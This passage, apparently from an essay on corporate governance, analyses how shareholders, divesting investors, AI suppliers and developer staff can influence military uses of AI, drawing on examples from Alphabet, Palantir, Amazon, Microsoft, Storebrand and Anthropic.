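At some of the most important companies, outside shareholders can rarely win a vote without the founders' support. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have held just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through a special class of shares. Palantir's three founders have an arrangement that can give them just under half the votes. Both groups are in a position like the Bronfmans' in the DuPont example, except that they can also defeat almost any proposal they dislike.

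Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote, but most shareholder proposals in the United States are only advisory. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition. One would have stopped sales to government agencies unless the board found that the sales did not contribute to rights violations, and it received 2.4% of the vote. The other asked for an independent study of the risks and received 27.5%. Investors were much more willing to ask for information than to restrict sales. In December 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported a proposal that Microsoft report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. The proposal followed news reports about Israel's use of Azure, and it failed.

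Neither proposal would have specified what the company should write into a military contract. A report could still be of some use, since outsiders know so little about military uses of AI. But shareholders voting on the contracts themselves would lack the knowledge that Broccardo and colleagues' model assumes they have, because they cannot estimate the harm from a classified system. The model also assumes that people agree about what the harm is and differ only in how much they care. Disputes over military AI are often about whether there is any harm at all, and many shareholders would say that arming their own country's forces with better software does good.

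Some investors have sold instead. In October 2024 Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, disclosed that it had sold its Palantir shares, worth about $24 million, because it feared that Palantir's work for Israel could involve Storebrand in violations of humanitarian law. Palantir was then worth roughly $100 billion, so Storebrand had owned about 0.02% of it, and the share price rose severalfold over the next year. The sale kept Storebrand's clients out of a business it objected to, and the disclosure made its reasons public. A sale that small would not be expected to change Palantir's cost of capital, which is consistent with Berk and van Binsbergen's calculation.

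Berk and van Binsbergen think investors can have more influence when they give money directly to companies. An investor can make a worthwhile project possible by funding it when nobody else would, but refusing to fund a profitable one achieves little because others will step in. Frontier AI developers raise a great deal of money directly from investors, who have been eager to provide it, as Anthropic's stock market listing showed. An investor who made military limits a condition of investing would therefore have the most influence early, when a developer had few other offers. Later, the developer could usually get the money from someone else.

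### Why suppliers are in a different position

The theory's main argument for voice does not apply to a supplier, which lacks a shareholder's right to vote and has only its contract and persuasion. The studies of engagement are somewhat more relevant, because much of what they record is private persuasion by investors with small stakes. They suggest that a supplier would probably find some requests much easier to win than others. Companies agreed more readily when they had a reputation to protect and could afford the change. A defense ministry has no customers to lose, although it must answer to legislators and the press. A supplier is therefore likely to have more success asking for better testing than asking the ministry to give up a use it wants.

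The evidence that divestment has little effect is also a poor guide to the effect of refusing a contract. When an investor sells, the company keeps its money and another investor takes over the shares, whereas a ministry that loses a supplier loses a product and has to find another. The effect on the ministry depends on how close the substitutes are, as in Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, but AI models are less interchangeable than shares. Refusal can therefore disrupt the ministry's work for a while, as the Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude showed.

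Suppliers also risk more punishment than investors do. A company cannot stop an investor from doing business with others, whereas the government threatened Anthropic's sales far beyond defense. Investors who criticize a company in public risk little, and studies of investor engagement record no equivalent of a supply-chain risk designation. Success rates measured among investors therefore probably overstate how freely suppliers can press their requests.

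Broccardo and colleagues briefly discuss workers who refuse to work for polluting companies, which is the part of their paper closest to a military supplier's position. If there is one dominant employer and enough workers refuse, the employer gives in, and the workers get both the job and the change they wanted. A defense ministry is the dominant buyer of military technology in its country, so developers that all refused the same use might be in a similar position. The comparison assumes that the buyer weighs only costs, as a company would, and that no developer agrees to supply that use.

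The discussion also applies to developers' own staff. The researchers expect a labor boycott to work better than a consumer boycott when workers are hard to replace, especially if they are highly qualified. Google's engineers were hard to replace when they opposed Project Maven in 2018, but much less so after later layoffs.
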